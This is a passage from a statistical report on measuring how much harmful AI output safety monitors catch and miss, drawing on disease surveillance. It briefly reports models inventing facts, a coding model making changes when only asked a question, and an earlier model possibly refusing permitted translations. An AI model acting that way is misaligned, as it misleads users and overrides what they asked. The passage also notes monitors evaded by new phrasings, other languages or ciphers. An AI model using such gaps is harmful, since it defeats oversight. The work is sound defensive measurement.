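A novelist may ask a chatbot for a poisoning scene and receive a story containing a recipe that works. Flags on fiction are usually false, but this story also meets the definition of the harm. If reviewers must choose one label from a list that includes "fiction", some will choose it, and the true case will be left out of the count. Suppose reviewers find 30 true cases in the medium stratum in an ordinary month, and 6 of them are also fiction. Labeling those 6 as fiction would lower the estimate for the stratum from 600 to 480.

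The form should have separate questions for whether the output meets the definition of the harm and which contexts apply to it, such as fiction or translation. Uganda's laboratory similarly tested each sample for measles and rubella in parallel, so it could find patients positive for both. Ethiopia's laboratory tested for rubella only when the measles result was negative or unclear, as Gemechu, Worku and colleagues (2022) explain in *Epidemiological analysis of rubella-confirmed cases from measles-suspected cases in Ethiopia*. This approach uses fewer tests but cannot detect a double infection.

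Anderson and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own method. An unvaccinated child exposed to measles may be vaccinated for protection and then carry both the vaccine strain and ordinary measles virus. The laboratory would report only the vaccine strain, because it has no separate test for the ordinary virus. Nobody has documented such a case. In laboratory mixtures, comparing the strengths of the two signals identified 90% of double infections and falsely flagged 2% of the other samples. But if only one vaccine-strain result in 1,000 were a double infection, this method would raise about 22 false alarms for every double infection it identified.

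### Recording what each false flag was

Reviewers who read a flag closely enough to reject it usually know why it was false, so recording the reason costs little. The company can then estimate every category from the same sample:

estimated events in category *k* = Σ N_h × (c_hk ÷ n_h)

where c_hk is the number of reviewed flags in stratum *h* that belong to category *k*. The table applies this to 300 medium-stratum reviews from an ordinary month and 300 from the month of the exercise.

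| Category | Reviews, ordinary month | Estimate | Reviews, exercise month | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 30 | 600 | 15 | 600 |
| Fiction | 90 | 1,800 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Authorised security work | 60 | 1,200 | 180 | 7,200 |
| Other false flags | 120 | 2,400 | 60 | 2,400 |
| All | 300 | 6,000 | 300 | 12,000 |

The categories show that security work accounts for the whole increase. If reviewers had recorded only true or false, the company would have seen its confirmation rate halve without knowing why, and might have blamed the monitor. For this calculation each flag needs exactly one category, so an output that is both fiction and harmful counts as a true case. The category estimates then add up to the number of flags, whereas estimates made separately for each category might not. Their errors are negatively correlated, because a sample with too many look-alikes tends to have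 too few true cases. Within a stratum, the covariance between categories *j* and *k* is −N_h² × p_j × p_k ÷ n_h, and an analyst who compares two categories should include this term.

Categories can also show how much removing one look-alike would help. Among the 11,749 Ethiopian samples that Gemechu and colleagues studied, 19.5% were positive for rubella, 10.1% were indeterminate and 70.3% were negative. Eliminating rubella would remove only about a fifth of these false flags, or about three-tenths if all the indeterminate results were rubella.

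Each category needs its own evidence, because ruling out one explanation does not establish another. Researchers had suggested counting patients as probable Zika cases if doctors tested them for chikungunya and ruled it out. *Interdependence between confirmed and discarded cases of dengue, chikungunya and Zika viruses* found no support for this in Brazilian records, where reports of Zika were independent of reports of chikungunya.

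### Giving the look-alike its own stratum

If the company can recognise look-alikes before review, it can make its estimate more precise by putting their flags in a separate stratum. Suppose the customer registers the accounts that will take part in the exercise. The company can then separate those accounts' 6,000 flags from the 6,000 ordinary ones, and use 50 of its 300 reviews on the exercise and 250 on the rest. If the exercise produces no true cases, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 114, compared with 151 when all the flags are in one stratum.

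The company should still review some flags in the exercise stratum, because a real attacker could use a registered account. If reviewers read 50 of these flags and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still about 6%, or 350 true cases. With 300 reviews and no harm, the limit falls to 1%, or 60 cases. The company has to decide how likely such an attack is and assign reviews accordingly.

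Thomas and colleagues propose a similar division for positive measles tests. Children vaccinated in the past 21 days who have no known exposure need no further public health response. Recently vaccinated children with a possible exposure get a full response while a laboratory identifies the strain. Anyone without a recent vaccination also gets a full response. These groups work well because investigators can establish vaccination and exposure without deciding whether the child has measles.

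Many look-alikes do not come from a registered list. The company could train a classifier on its reviewers' labels to recognise fiction, run it on every flag, and use the results to sort the flags into strata. As with monitor scores, the classifier's mistakes would make the strata less useful but would not bias the estimate.

Even well-chosen strata need regular new reviews because their confirmation rates can change. With 75 medium-stratum reviews a week, the company would expect about 7 or 8 confirmations if the rate were 10% and about 4 if it were 5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over four weeks it would expect about 30 or 15, a difference that chance is much less likely to produce. The company should also draw extra samples after anything that could change the mix of flagged cases, such as a new model, an update to the monitor or a sudden rise in flags.

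### Zika, dengue and chikungunya

When investigators have no fresh random sample, they must estimate the confusion from studies done elsewhere. Oidtman, España and Perkins (2021), in *Co-circulation and misdiagnosis led to underestimation of the 2015–2017 Zika epidemic*, tried this for 43 countries in the Americas. Diagnosing Zika, chikungunya or dengue from symptoms alone is unreliable. *Chikungunya Virus*, a review article, cites a study in Nicaragua in which doctors using only symptoms correctly identified just 41.2% of chikungunya patients and 66.7% of dengue patients.

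The countries had reported 679,414 Zika cases, three-quarters of them without laboratory confirmation, and about 3.7 million cases of dengue and chikungunya. Oidtman and colleagues kept the total fixed and redistributed the cases between Zika and the other two diseases combined. For each country and month they used the relation

reported Zika share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

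where *p* is the real Zika share and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. They took the error rates from published studies, with separate values for confirmed and suspected cases, and repeated the calculation with 1,000 random draws to reflect the uncertainty.

If all laboratory confirmations came from PCR tests, there were about 944,700 Zika cases (884,900 to 996,400), 39% more than countries reported. If they all came from antibody tests, there were about 608,400 (442,000 to 821,800), 10% fewer than reported. The researchers consider the PCR figure more realistic, partly because PCR tests were available earlier in the epidemic. Both estimates leave out unreported infections.

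The results depend heavily on the error rates. If doctors diagnose 10% of a country's suspected cases as Zika, the real share would be 28% under the Brazilian health ministry's 2016 case definition, which had a sensitivity of 28.6% and a specificity of 97.3% in a study in Rio de Janeiro. Under the WHO definition, with a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 63.5%, doctors would label 36.5% of patients as Zika even if none had it, so a reported share of 10% would be impossible. Where countries reported little Zika, the model therefore gives more weight to error rates that imply many missed cases. It raised Brazil's total by 22% and Bolivia's by 58%, and lowered Venezuela's by 77% and Jamaica's by 40%. These differences reflect which error rates fit the reported shares, and are weak evidence of how doctors in each country diagnosed patients.

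Grouping the data differently also changed the estimate. Still assuming PCR tests, the model estimated 1,039,600 cases from monthly totals for the whole region, but 227,600 from one total for the whole region and period. The method assumes that Zika's share was the same among confirmed and suspected cases, which seems doubtful if doctors chose whom to test. PCR testing a random sample of suspected patients soon after their symptoms began, even in just a few countries, would have been a useful check.

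### Look-alikes in AI outputs

An AI's translation can look harmful when it is not. If a user asks a chatbot to translate a hateful post, the output contains hateful words, but the user may be a moderator, a researcher or the post's target. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from difficult real conversations. In the hate category, the share of outputs scored as not violating policy fell from 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, so the apparent violation rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

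The report's table still lists the score of 0.868, with a note about the translations. Without a corrected score, readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than its predecessor on the remaining requests. The score may have dropped because the earlier model refused more of the translations. If so, the newer model scored lower for doing something the policy permits.

Fiction is harder to judge, because a story can depict a crime with or without explaining how to commit it. A monitor that responds mainly to topic will flag both kinds. The reviewer has to check whether any instructions in the story would work in real life, which may require an expert.

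A request to find a weakness in a server may be harmless if it comes from the owner and harmful if it comes from an attacker, even when the output is the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity monitors may flag valuable defensive work, and it runs a programme that gives verified defenders wider access. Membership of such a programme could define a stratum, since the company knows who is a member before review. Reviewers could also see the authorisation, which might not be clear from the conversation alone.

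Some false flags come from the measuring process. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would deceive users, OpenAI removed identifying details from real conversations and had the new model write the final reply. OpenAI found more invented facts than with the earlier model, but believes that removing the details may have caused false positives and may have affected the two models differently. For instance, if the process replaced a customer's name with a made-up one, a reply using the real name could look like an invention. Reviewers who saw only the altered conversation would then confirm the false flag.

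Other false flags occur when a model considers something without doing it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor read a model's reasoning to judge whether a piece of medical evidence had influenced its answer. The monitor sometimes flagged cases in which the model had considered the matching diagnosis but given a different one. Telling the monitor to work out the final answer first helped only a little.

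Grouping flags by cause can also explain a difference between models. OpenAI used a monitor to compare GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on internal coding tasks, then sorted the flagged runs by the user's situation and the model's action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Several of the groups that had grown involved recognisable behaviour, such as making changes when the user had only asked a question, which developers would not have known to fix from an overall rate alone.

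### Borderline cases

Some outputs resemble the harm so closely that careful reviewers disagree about whether they meet its definition. Someone has to decide what the definition covers before a better monitor can help classify these cases.

OpenAI's coding monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read runs graded 3 or 4. In tests, the monitor gave a grade of at least 3 in 97.6% of its readings of 21 runs that people had clearly placed at level 3, but in only 69% of its readings of 63 runs that people considered borderline. It gave the borderline runs at least a 2 in 98.2% of readings, so it nearly always detected a problem and differed mainly over how serious it was. Combining the two sets lowers the sensitivity at level 3 from 97.6% to about 76%.

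Measles definitions differ between countries too. According to Filardo and colleagues, a positive IgM test in someone without a recent vaccination confirms measles in the United States, Japan and England. Canada also requires either a link to a PCR-confirmed case or travel to an area with measles, and Australia treats the IgM result as only suggestive. A child with the same symptoms and blood test could therefore count as a confirmed case in England but not in Canada.

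The company could ask reviewers to label outputs as clear cases, borderline cases or false flags, and publish two estimates. Suppose reviewers find 30 clear cases and 24 borderline ones among 300 reviewed flags from the medium stratum in an ordinary month. Counting only the clear cases gives an estimate of 600 true cases in the stratum, and including the borderline ones gives 1,080. The difference of 480 is more than four times the standard error of the lower estimate, so a clearer definition would reduce the uncertainty more than additional reviews would.

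Any change to the definition also breaks the comparison with earlier months. If the company adopts a broader definition in June, reviewers should also apply it to a random sample of May's flags. Otherwise, readers could mistake the effect of the new definition for an increase in harm.

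## True cases the monitor never flagged

The company estimates that its 20,000 flags contain 1,920 true cases. Nobody has read any of the other 9,980,000 outputs, so this estimate is only a lower bound on the month's total, however many flags reviewers check. The same flags and verdicts could come from a monitor with 96% sensitivity, which would have missed 80 true cases, or from one with 40% sensitivity, which would have missed 2,880.

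The bound can also fall while harm stays the same. Suppose people who want dangerous instructions learn a phrasing that the monitor doesn't recognise, and it misses a quarter of the true cases it used to flag. The company's estimate would drop from 1,920 to 1,440, which would look like progress.

### The rule of three

To learn about missed cases, reviewers have to read outputs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they read 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and find no harm. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

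(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use it when they read reports of operations without complications in more than 30 patients.

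After 1,000 clean reviews, the upper limit is 0.3%, or about 29,900 missed cases. That is more than 15 times the 1,920 found among the flags. If the monitor missed that many, it would be catching only 6% of true cases. Lowering the limit to 1,920 would take 3 × 9,980,000 ÷ 1,920, or about 15,600 clean reviews. Even then, the company could say only that its monitor probably catches at least half of true cases.

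The limit is not an estimate of the harm, and in the example it is hundreds of times the true figure of 80. The same problem arises in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects that emerge only after a drug goes on sale, and the result can be higher than the true frequency.

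The usual estimate is no better with so few reviews. If the monitor missed 80 cases, about 124 in every 125 random samples of 1,000 would contain none of them, and the company would estimate zero. The remaining sample would contain one, and the company would estimate 9,980. These estimates average about 80, so the method is unbiased, but no single sample gives an estimate close to 80. One mistaken confirmation would also add 9,980 to the estimate, which a later section covers.

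A clean sample is also weaker evidence if the reviewers overlook harm. When a medical study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful outputs they read, the upper limit on the harm rate after 1,000 clean reviews rises from 0.3% to 0.375%.

### Looking just below the threshold

The monitor scores every output, including those it does not flag, so the company can divide the unflagged outputs into strata too. Missed cases are probably most common just below the flagging threshold. The table shows one way to allocate the 80 reviews, with most in the top band.

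| Monitor score | Outputs | Missed cases | Reviews | Cases reviewers expect to find | Upper limit if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | 20,000 | 60 | 600 | 1.8 | 100 |
| Middle | 480,000 | 15 | 200 | 0.006 | 7,200 |
| Lowest | 9,480,000 | 5 | 200 | 0.0001 | 142,200 |

Reviewers now have about a five-in-six chance of finding a missed case, compared with less than one in a hundred for a simple random sample. If they find two, the company would estimate 67 missed cases in the top band. It could use this estimate to decide whether to lower the threshold.

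But the company knows less about the lowest band than before, because that band contains nearly the whole stream and gets only 200 reviews. Even if the company assumes that harm becomes rarer as the score falls, it can't rule out a rate of several in a thousand in the lowest band, which would be tens of thousands of cases.

A stronger assumption would help, for example that each band's rate is at most a tenth of the rate in the band above. Two harmful outputs in 600 reviews put the upper limit for the top band at about 1.05%, so the limits for the other two would be 0.105% and 0.0105%. Together, the limits allow about 1,700 missed cases. The assumption is true in this example, but 400 reviews in the lower bands are far too few to check it.

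### A second detector

A monitor's score is unreliable for harms unlike those in its training data. A monitor trained on English examples, for instance, may score a recipe for poison in Yoruba as low as a harmless recipe. The company can look for such cases with a different detector, such as a language model trained on other data or a list of chemical names. It runs this detector on the unflagged outputs and uses the results to form strata.

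If the second detector marks 10,000 of the unflagged outputs, including 50 of the 80 missed cases, reviewers who read 500 of the marked outputs would expect to find two or three true cases. This helps only if the second detector recognises some of what the monitor misses. User reports could form another stratum, although some users report carelessly or maliciously.

The company could skip the sampling and estimate the number of missed cases from the overlap between the monitor and a second detector, as ecologists do when they count animals by *capture–recapture*. The estimate is correct only if the second detector catches the same share of the cases the monitor missed as of the cases it flagged. Suppose there are 2,000 true cases, of which the monitor flagged 1,920 and missed 80. If the second detector, run on all the outputs, catches half of each group, it finds 1,000 true cases, 960 of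 which the monitor flagged. The company would correctly estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 96% and the number of missed cases at 80. But if both detectors learned from similar examples, the second might catch 960 of the flagged cases and just 5 of the missed ones. The company would then put the monitor's sensitivity at 99.5% and estimate 10 missed cases instead of 80.

Some cases will score low on every detector. The five in the lowest band might be instructions in a cipher that neither detector can decode. The company should still give every output some chance of review, as Pinterest does. But with 200 reviews in that band, the chance of drawing one of the five is about 1 in 9,500. If reviewers did draw one, it would add 47,400 true cases to the estimate. The company is more likely to learn about the cipher from a complaint or an outside researcher. It could then search for the cipher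 and put the matching outputs in their own stratum.

### Estimating recall for a keyword filter

Sampling the unflagged events is much more practical when the monitor misses a lot. If reviewers find that a share *p* of the *U* unflagged events is harmful, and there are *T* true cases among the flags, then

recall = T ÷ (T + p × U)

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how to estimate *p* cheaply. They were responding to a European Union law that requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. They argue that it should mean precision and recall, which they connect to rights that the law has to balance. Each false flag interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while each missed case may leave discriminatory content in view. The platform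 also has a right to conduct its business, so the cost of labelling matters legally as well as practically.

They tested the idea on about 1.7 million comments from news websites, of which about 100,000 were rated toxic by at least half of the human raters who saw them. They built a ten-keyword filter as a stand-in for a moderation system. It removed about 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%. A filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of about 94%, since only 5.9% of the comments were toxic.

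Of the comments the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic. The task was to estimate this share to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, which would place the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. To form strata, Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier and sorted these comments by its score. They compared score intervals of equal width, strata with equal numbers of comments, and an ideal division that requires knowing every label in advance. They also compared labeling the same number of comments in each stratum with the optimal allocation and with an approximation of it based on a pilot.

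The pilot method treats each stratum as if it contained one extra toxic comment and one extra harmless one, to guard against pilots that find no true cases. The table shows how many labels each design needed with eight strata. The practical design used equal-sized strata with 50 pilot labels each, while the ideal design used information that a platform would not have.

| Classifier used to form strata | Practical design | Ideal design |
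|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 2,247 | – |
| Simple word-based classifier | 1,242 | 991 |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 961 | 628 |
| RoBERTa, a larger language model | 940 | 353 |

Wei and colleagues say the best designs saved up to half of the labels, though the RoBERTa figures work out to a saving of 58%. The worst designs needed as many labels as a simple random sample. More strata helped when the allocation was optimal, but with a pilot, adding strata eventually wasted labels because each stratum needed its own pilot labels. For rarer harms, larger pilots helped but extra strata did not.

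These counts leave out the 100,000 labelled comments set aside for training the classifiers. Saving 1,300 labels would not justify collecting so many, so the method makes most sense for a platform that already has a suitable classifier. Even with the method, measuring very rare misses takes a lot of review. To estimate the company's 80 missed cases to within 20% from a simple random sample, reviewers would have to read about 5.4 million outputs, and a 58% saving would still leave more than 2 million.

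### Six Reddit forums

Wei and colleagues then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit forums, using data from December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each forum and used a classifier trained on a seventh forum to sort the visible ones into eight equal-sized strata. An annotator labelled 50 comments per stratum, at about 600 an hour.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall at most |
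|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The recall figures are upper bounds because records of removed comments were incomplete, so the calculation counts every removal as a correctly identified attack. This inflates recall especially for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one removed comment in ten was an attack, the forum's recall would be 34%. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, while the law concerns only automated systems.

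The paper estimates that stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though the classifier came from a different forum. But the published confidence intervals appear too narrow. For r/politics, the interval for the share of attacks runs from 6.42% to 7.58%, based on 400 labels. Yet the paper calculates that estimating this share to within 20% would take 1,033 labels, which implies an interval of roughly 4.8% to 9.2% for 400. The upper bound on recall would then be between 8% and 14%. The contrast between r/politics and r/legaladvice still holds with the wider interval, but it is no longer conclusive that r/politics has the most attacks of the six subreddits.

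### What platforms now report

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since filled part of the gap. It requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately, describe how they calculated them, and give a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to violating content. However, it requires recall "for automatically removed content", when recall also depends on the violating content the system left up. It also does not specify which items to test.

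Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. If a platform calculated all three figures from one set of items, they also determine what share of that set was violating:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

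The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100.00% | 96% | 52% | under 0.01% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |

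YouTube's figures show that a system can be nearly 99% accurate and still miss almost every violation. Pinterest, X and TikTok report high recall, but they probably tested their systems on content that had already been singled out as suspicious, because violations cannot plausibly make up three-quarters or more of everything people post. Recall measured this way leaves out violations that were never singled out. Snapchat's figures (84%, 94% and 95%) cannot all come from a single set of items, because precision and recall that high would require an accuracy close to 90%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems.

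### A judge that flagged nothing

A monitor can also miss most of the true cases. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. A model judge scores each conversation, and an automatic gate decides whether it passes. In one batch of test conversations, people found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). Pooled over several batches, recall was about 18%.

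In another batch of 100 conversations with the same agent, the gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The usual correction, which the next section explains, adjusts the flag rate for the monitor's known error rates. For a gate with a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% is corrected to 50%, but a flag rate of zero stays at zero whatever the sensitivity.

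A gate that flags nothing can still limit the true defect rate if it is known to catch some minimum share of defects, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it puts no limit on the rate is slightly too strong in general. If the gate were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 would limit the flag rate to about 3%, and therefore the defect rate to about 15%. But this gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity may be zero, and the absence of flags doesn't limit the defect rate.

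The judge had recorded many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 conversations in a set of 220, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond, or broke a fixed rule.

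The percentages may not apply to ordinary customers, because the conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult situations. The count of 23 defects also comes from a single analyst's review. When two people independently read 80 conversations from the project, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so human review probably missed some defects as well.

The notes could have served as a second detector. Reviewers could have read a random sample of the 125 conversations with notes and another of the 95 without, then weighted the results by group size to estimate the defect rate, even though the gate flagged nothing.

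## Correcting flag rates with known error rates or a model judge

A company that knew its monitor's error rates could estimate prevalence without reading any flags. Let θ be the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The monitor flags a share *s* of the true cases and a share *f* of the harmless events, so

flag rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

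Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.2%, the false positive rate is 0.1808% and the sensitivity is 96%. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flag rate gives 0.0192%, and subtracting it from the sensitivity gives 95.8%. Dividing the first result by the second gives the true prevalence of 0.02%.

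### Why the correction fails for rare harms

In practice the company has to estimate the error rates. Suppose reviewers confirm that 10,000 outputs are harmless, and the monitor has flagged 18 of them. The estimated false positive rate is 0.18%, almost exactly right, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.28%. The table shows the corrected rate for different values in that range.

| False positive rate | Corrected number of harmful outputs |
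|---|---|
| 0.107% (bottom of the interval) | about 9,700 |
| 0.180% (estimate) | about 2,090 |
| 0.190% | about 1,040 |
| 0.284% (top of the interval) | about −8,800 |

The true number is 2,000, so the result could be anything from below zero to nearly five times that. The correction subtracts one small number from another of almost the same size, so a slight error in either is large compared with the difference. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the company thought its monitor caught 80% of true cases instead of the actual 96%, it would estimate 2,400 harmful outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related estimator that an error in the false positive rate has (1 − θ) ÷ θ times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity. The same ratio holds for this correction, and in the example it is 4,999.

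Verifying flags gives a far more precise estimate. The company's original 1,000 flag reviews gave a standard error of 136 true cases before the finite-population correction, while the 10,000 reviews of harmless outputs give a standard error of about 4,430. Reviewers would need to check about 10.6 million harmless outputs to reduce that to 136, which is more than the model produces in a month. Nearly all of those reviews would only confirm that the monitor was right not to flag an output, whereas every review of a flag helps separate true flags from false ones.

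The correction can require more human labels than a simple random sample that ignores the monitor. Choi and colleagues compare the two approaches by dividing the number of labels needed to estimate a rate from a simple random sample by the number needed to measure a classifier's error rates well enough for equal precision. For the company's monitor the ratio is 0.10, so the correction needs about ten times as many labels. When the harm is rare, the ratio is roughly θ × (s − f)² ÷ f, so the correction saves labels only if the false positive rate is lower than the prevalence.

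Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reach a similar condition for *model judges*, which are language models that label events in place of human reviewers or ahead of them. They assume that the judge can label an unlimited number of events and that people label a large random sample. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless events, their formula gives these ranges:

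| Judge's accuracy | Prevalences at which the correction beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% to 99.9% |

At the company's prevalence of 0.02%, the judge would have to be right 99.98% of the time.

False positives matter at the prevalences Pinterest measures. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the language model labeling the samples has a 0.1% false positive rate, about half of its positive labels are wrong. At 90% sensitivity, the measured prevalence would be 90% too high. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false positives low, and normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to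 detect.

That rule seems sensible for deciding when the raw figure is too biased to use, but it does not make the corrected figure precise. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 20% with the error rates above, a team would have to check about 119,000 randomly chosen harmless items just to measure the false positive rate.

The company can use a known sensitivity without doing the subtraction. It verifies a sample of its flags to estimate how many are true cases, then divides by the sensitivity: 1,920 ÷ 0.96 = 2,000. This accounts for the missed cases and doesn't require the false positive rate. But the sensitivity has to be accurate for live traffic. A monitor might catch 96% of the test prompts that the company's staff wrote but a much smaller share of the harmful prompts that users write.

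### Carrying error rates to a new population

Measuring error rates once and reusing them would save a lot of labelling. The correction stays valid in a new population, even if the prevalence is different, as long as the monitor flags the same share of true cases and the same share of harmless events as before. An old confirmation rate usually becomes wrong when the prevalence changes.

The next table compares the two shortcuts when something has changed since the company measured its rates. It assumes the company knows the old rates exactly, and divides the true flags by the sensitivity so that both columns estimate all harmful outputs.

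| What changed | Harmful outputs | Flags | Estimate from old error rates | Estimate from old confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm fell by 90% | 200 | 18,275 | 200 | 1,828 |
| False positive rate rose from 0.18% to 0.20% | 2,000 | 21,916 | 4,000 | 2,192 |

Neither shortcut is safe, but a fresh random sample of flags would give about the right answer in both cases.

Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen correction because of cases like the one in the first row. In a simulation, they kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the human-labelled data. Of the methods they compared, only the correction remained unbiased. But they gave the judge the same error rates in both sets of data, which the correction requires.

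Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked that condition on exam questions and found large differences in Youden's J, which is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A second judge showed a similar gap. On maths questions the gaps were smaller, and the data were consistent with no gap.

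These differences matter because the correction divides by J. If the company's assumed false positive rate is too low, its estimate is too high by roughly the size of that error divided by J, so a J of 0.09 magnifies the error about elevenfold. In the exam data, using one set of error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In a simulation with a large enough gap between the two values of J, the shared correction was more biased than the judge's raw scores.

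Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share error rates between models, but one that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. For rare harms, the company also needs to check that the uncertainty in the false positive rate is small compared with the prevalence. A high J does not guarantee this, and the correction fails for the company's monitor even though its J is 0.958.

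### Prediction-powered inference

A model judge can reduce the number of human labels without anyone assuming that its error rates are stable. In *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, the judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the analyst uses the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the judge's average:

estimated rate = judge's rate on everything − average of (judge's label − human label) in the sample

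Suppose the company has a model judge read all 20,000 flags. The judge labels 2,400 harmful, of which 1,680 are true cases. It labels the other 17,600 harmless, but 240 of those are also true cases. The judge's raw rate is 12%, while the true rate among flags is 9.6%. People then read 1,000 flags chosen at random. On average, they would find 36 that the judge wrongly labeled harmful and 12 true cases that it missed, so the judge's count in the sample would be too high by 24 in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 12% gives 9.6%, or 1,920 true cases.

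*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, notes that for an average it is the same as the "difference estimator" long used in surveys. It is also a case of the doubly robust estimator described earlier. If the judge's labels serve as the predictions and every flag has the same chance of human review, *n* ÷ N, the doubly robust formula becomes

Σ (judge's labels on all flags) + (N ÷ n) × Σ (human label − judge's label in the sample)

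Dividing by N gives the PPI formula. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) also describes the original PPI method as a special case of augmented inverse-probability weighting, another name for this family.

The original version lacks one of the protections found in this family of methods. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this version may give wrong answers if an item's chance of being labelled by a human depends on what is recorded about it. Suppose the company reviews 350 of the flags that the judge called harmful and 650 of the others. Reviewers would expect to find 105 false alarms and about 9 missed cases. Averaging these differences without weights would lower the estimated rate from the judge's 12% to 2.4%, or about 480 true cases instead of 1,920. Weighting each group by its real size corrects the estimate.

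PPI can also be less precise than human labels alone if the judge makes many mistakes. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight *w*:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the value that minimises the variance. In the example, this value is about 0.69, the difference between the confirmation rates for the judge's two verdicts (70% and 1.4%).

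Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be under their assumptions. They show that another estimator is equally precise. For yes-or-no labels, it is the stratified estimator with the judge's verdicts as the strata, which gives 2,400 × 70% + 17,600 × 1.36% = 1,920.

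How much the judge helps depends on the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, based on simulations, that a judge is worth using if this squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Among the company's flags it is 0.57. If the company instead treated its monitor as the judge for all 10,000,000 outputs and had people label a simple random sample of them, the squared correlation would be only 0.09. Compared with human labels alone, the original PPI would then have about nine times the variance, and PPI++ would have only 9% less variance.

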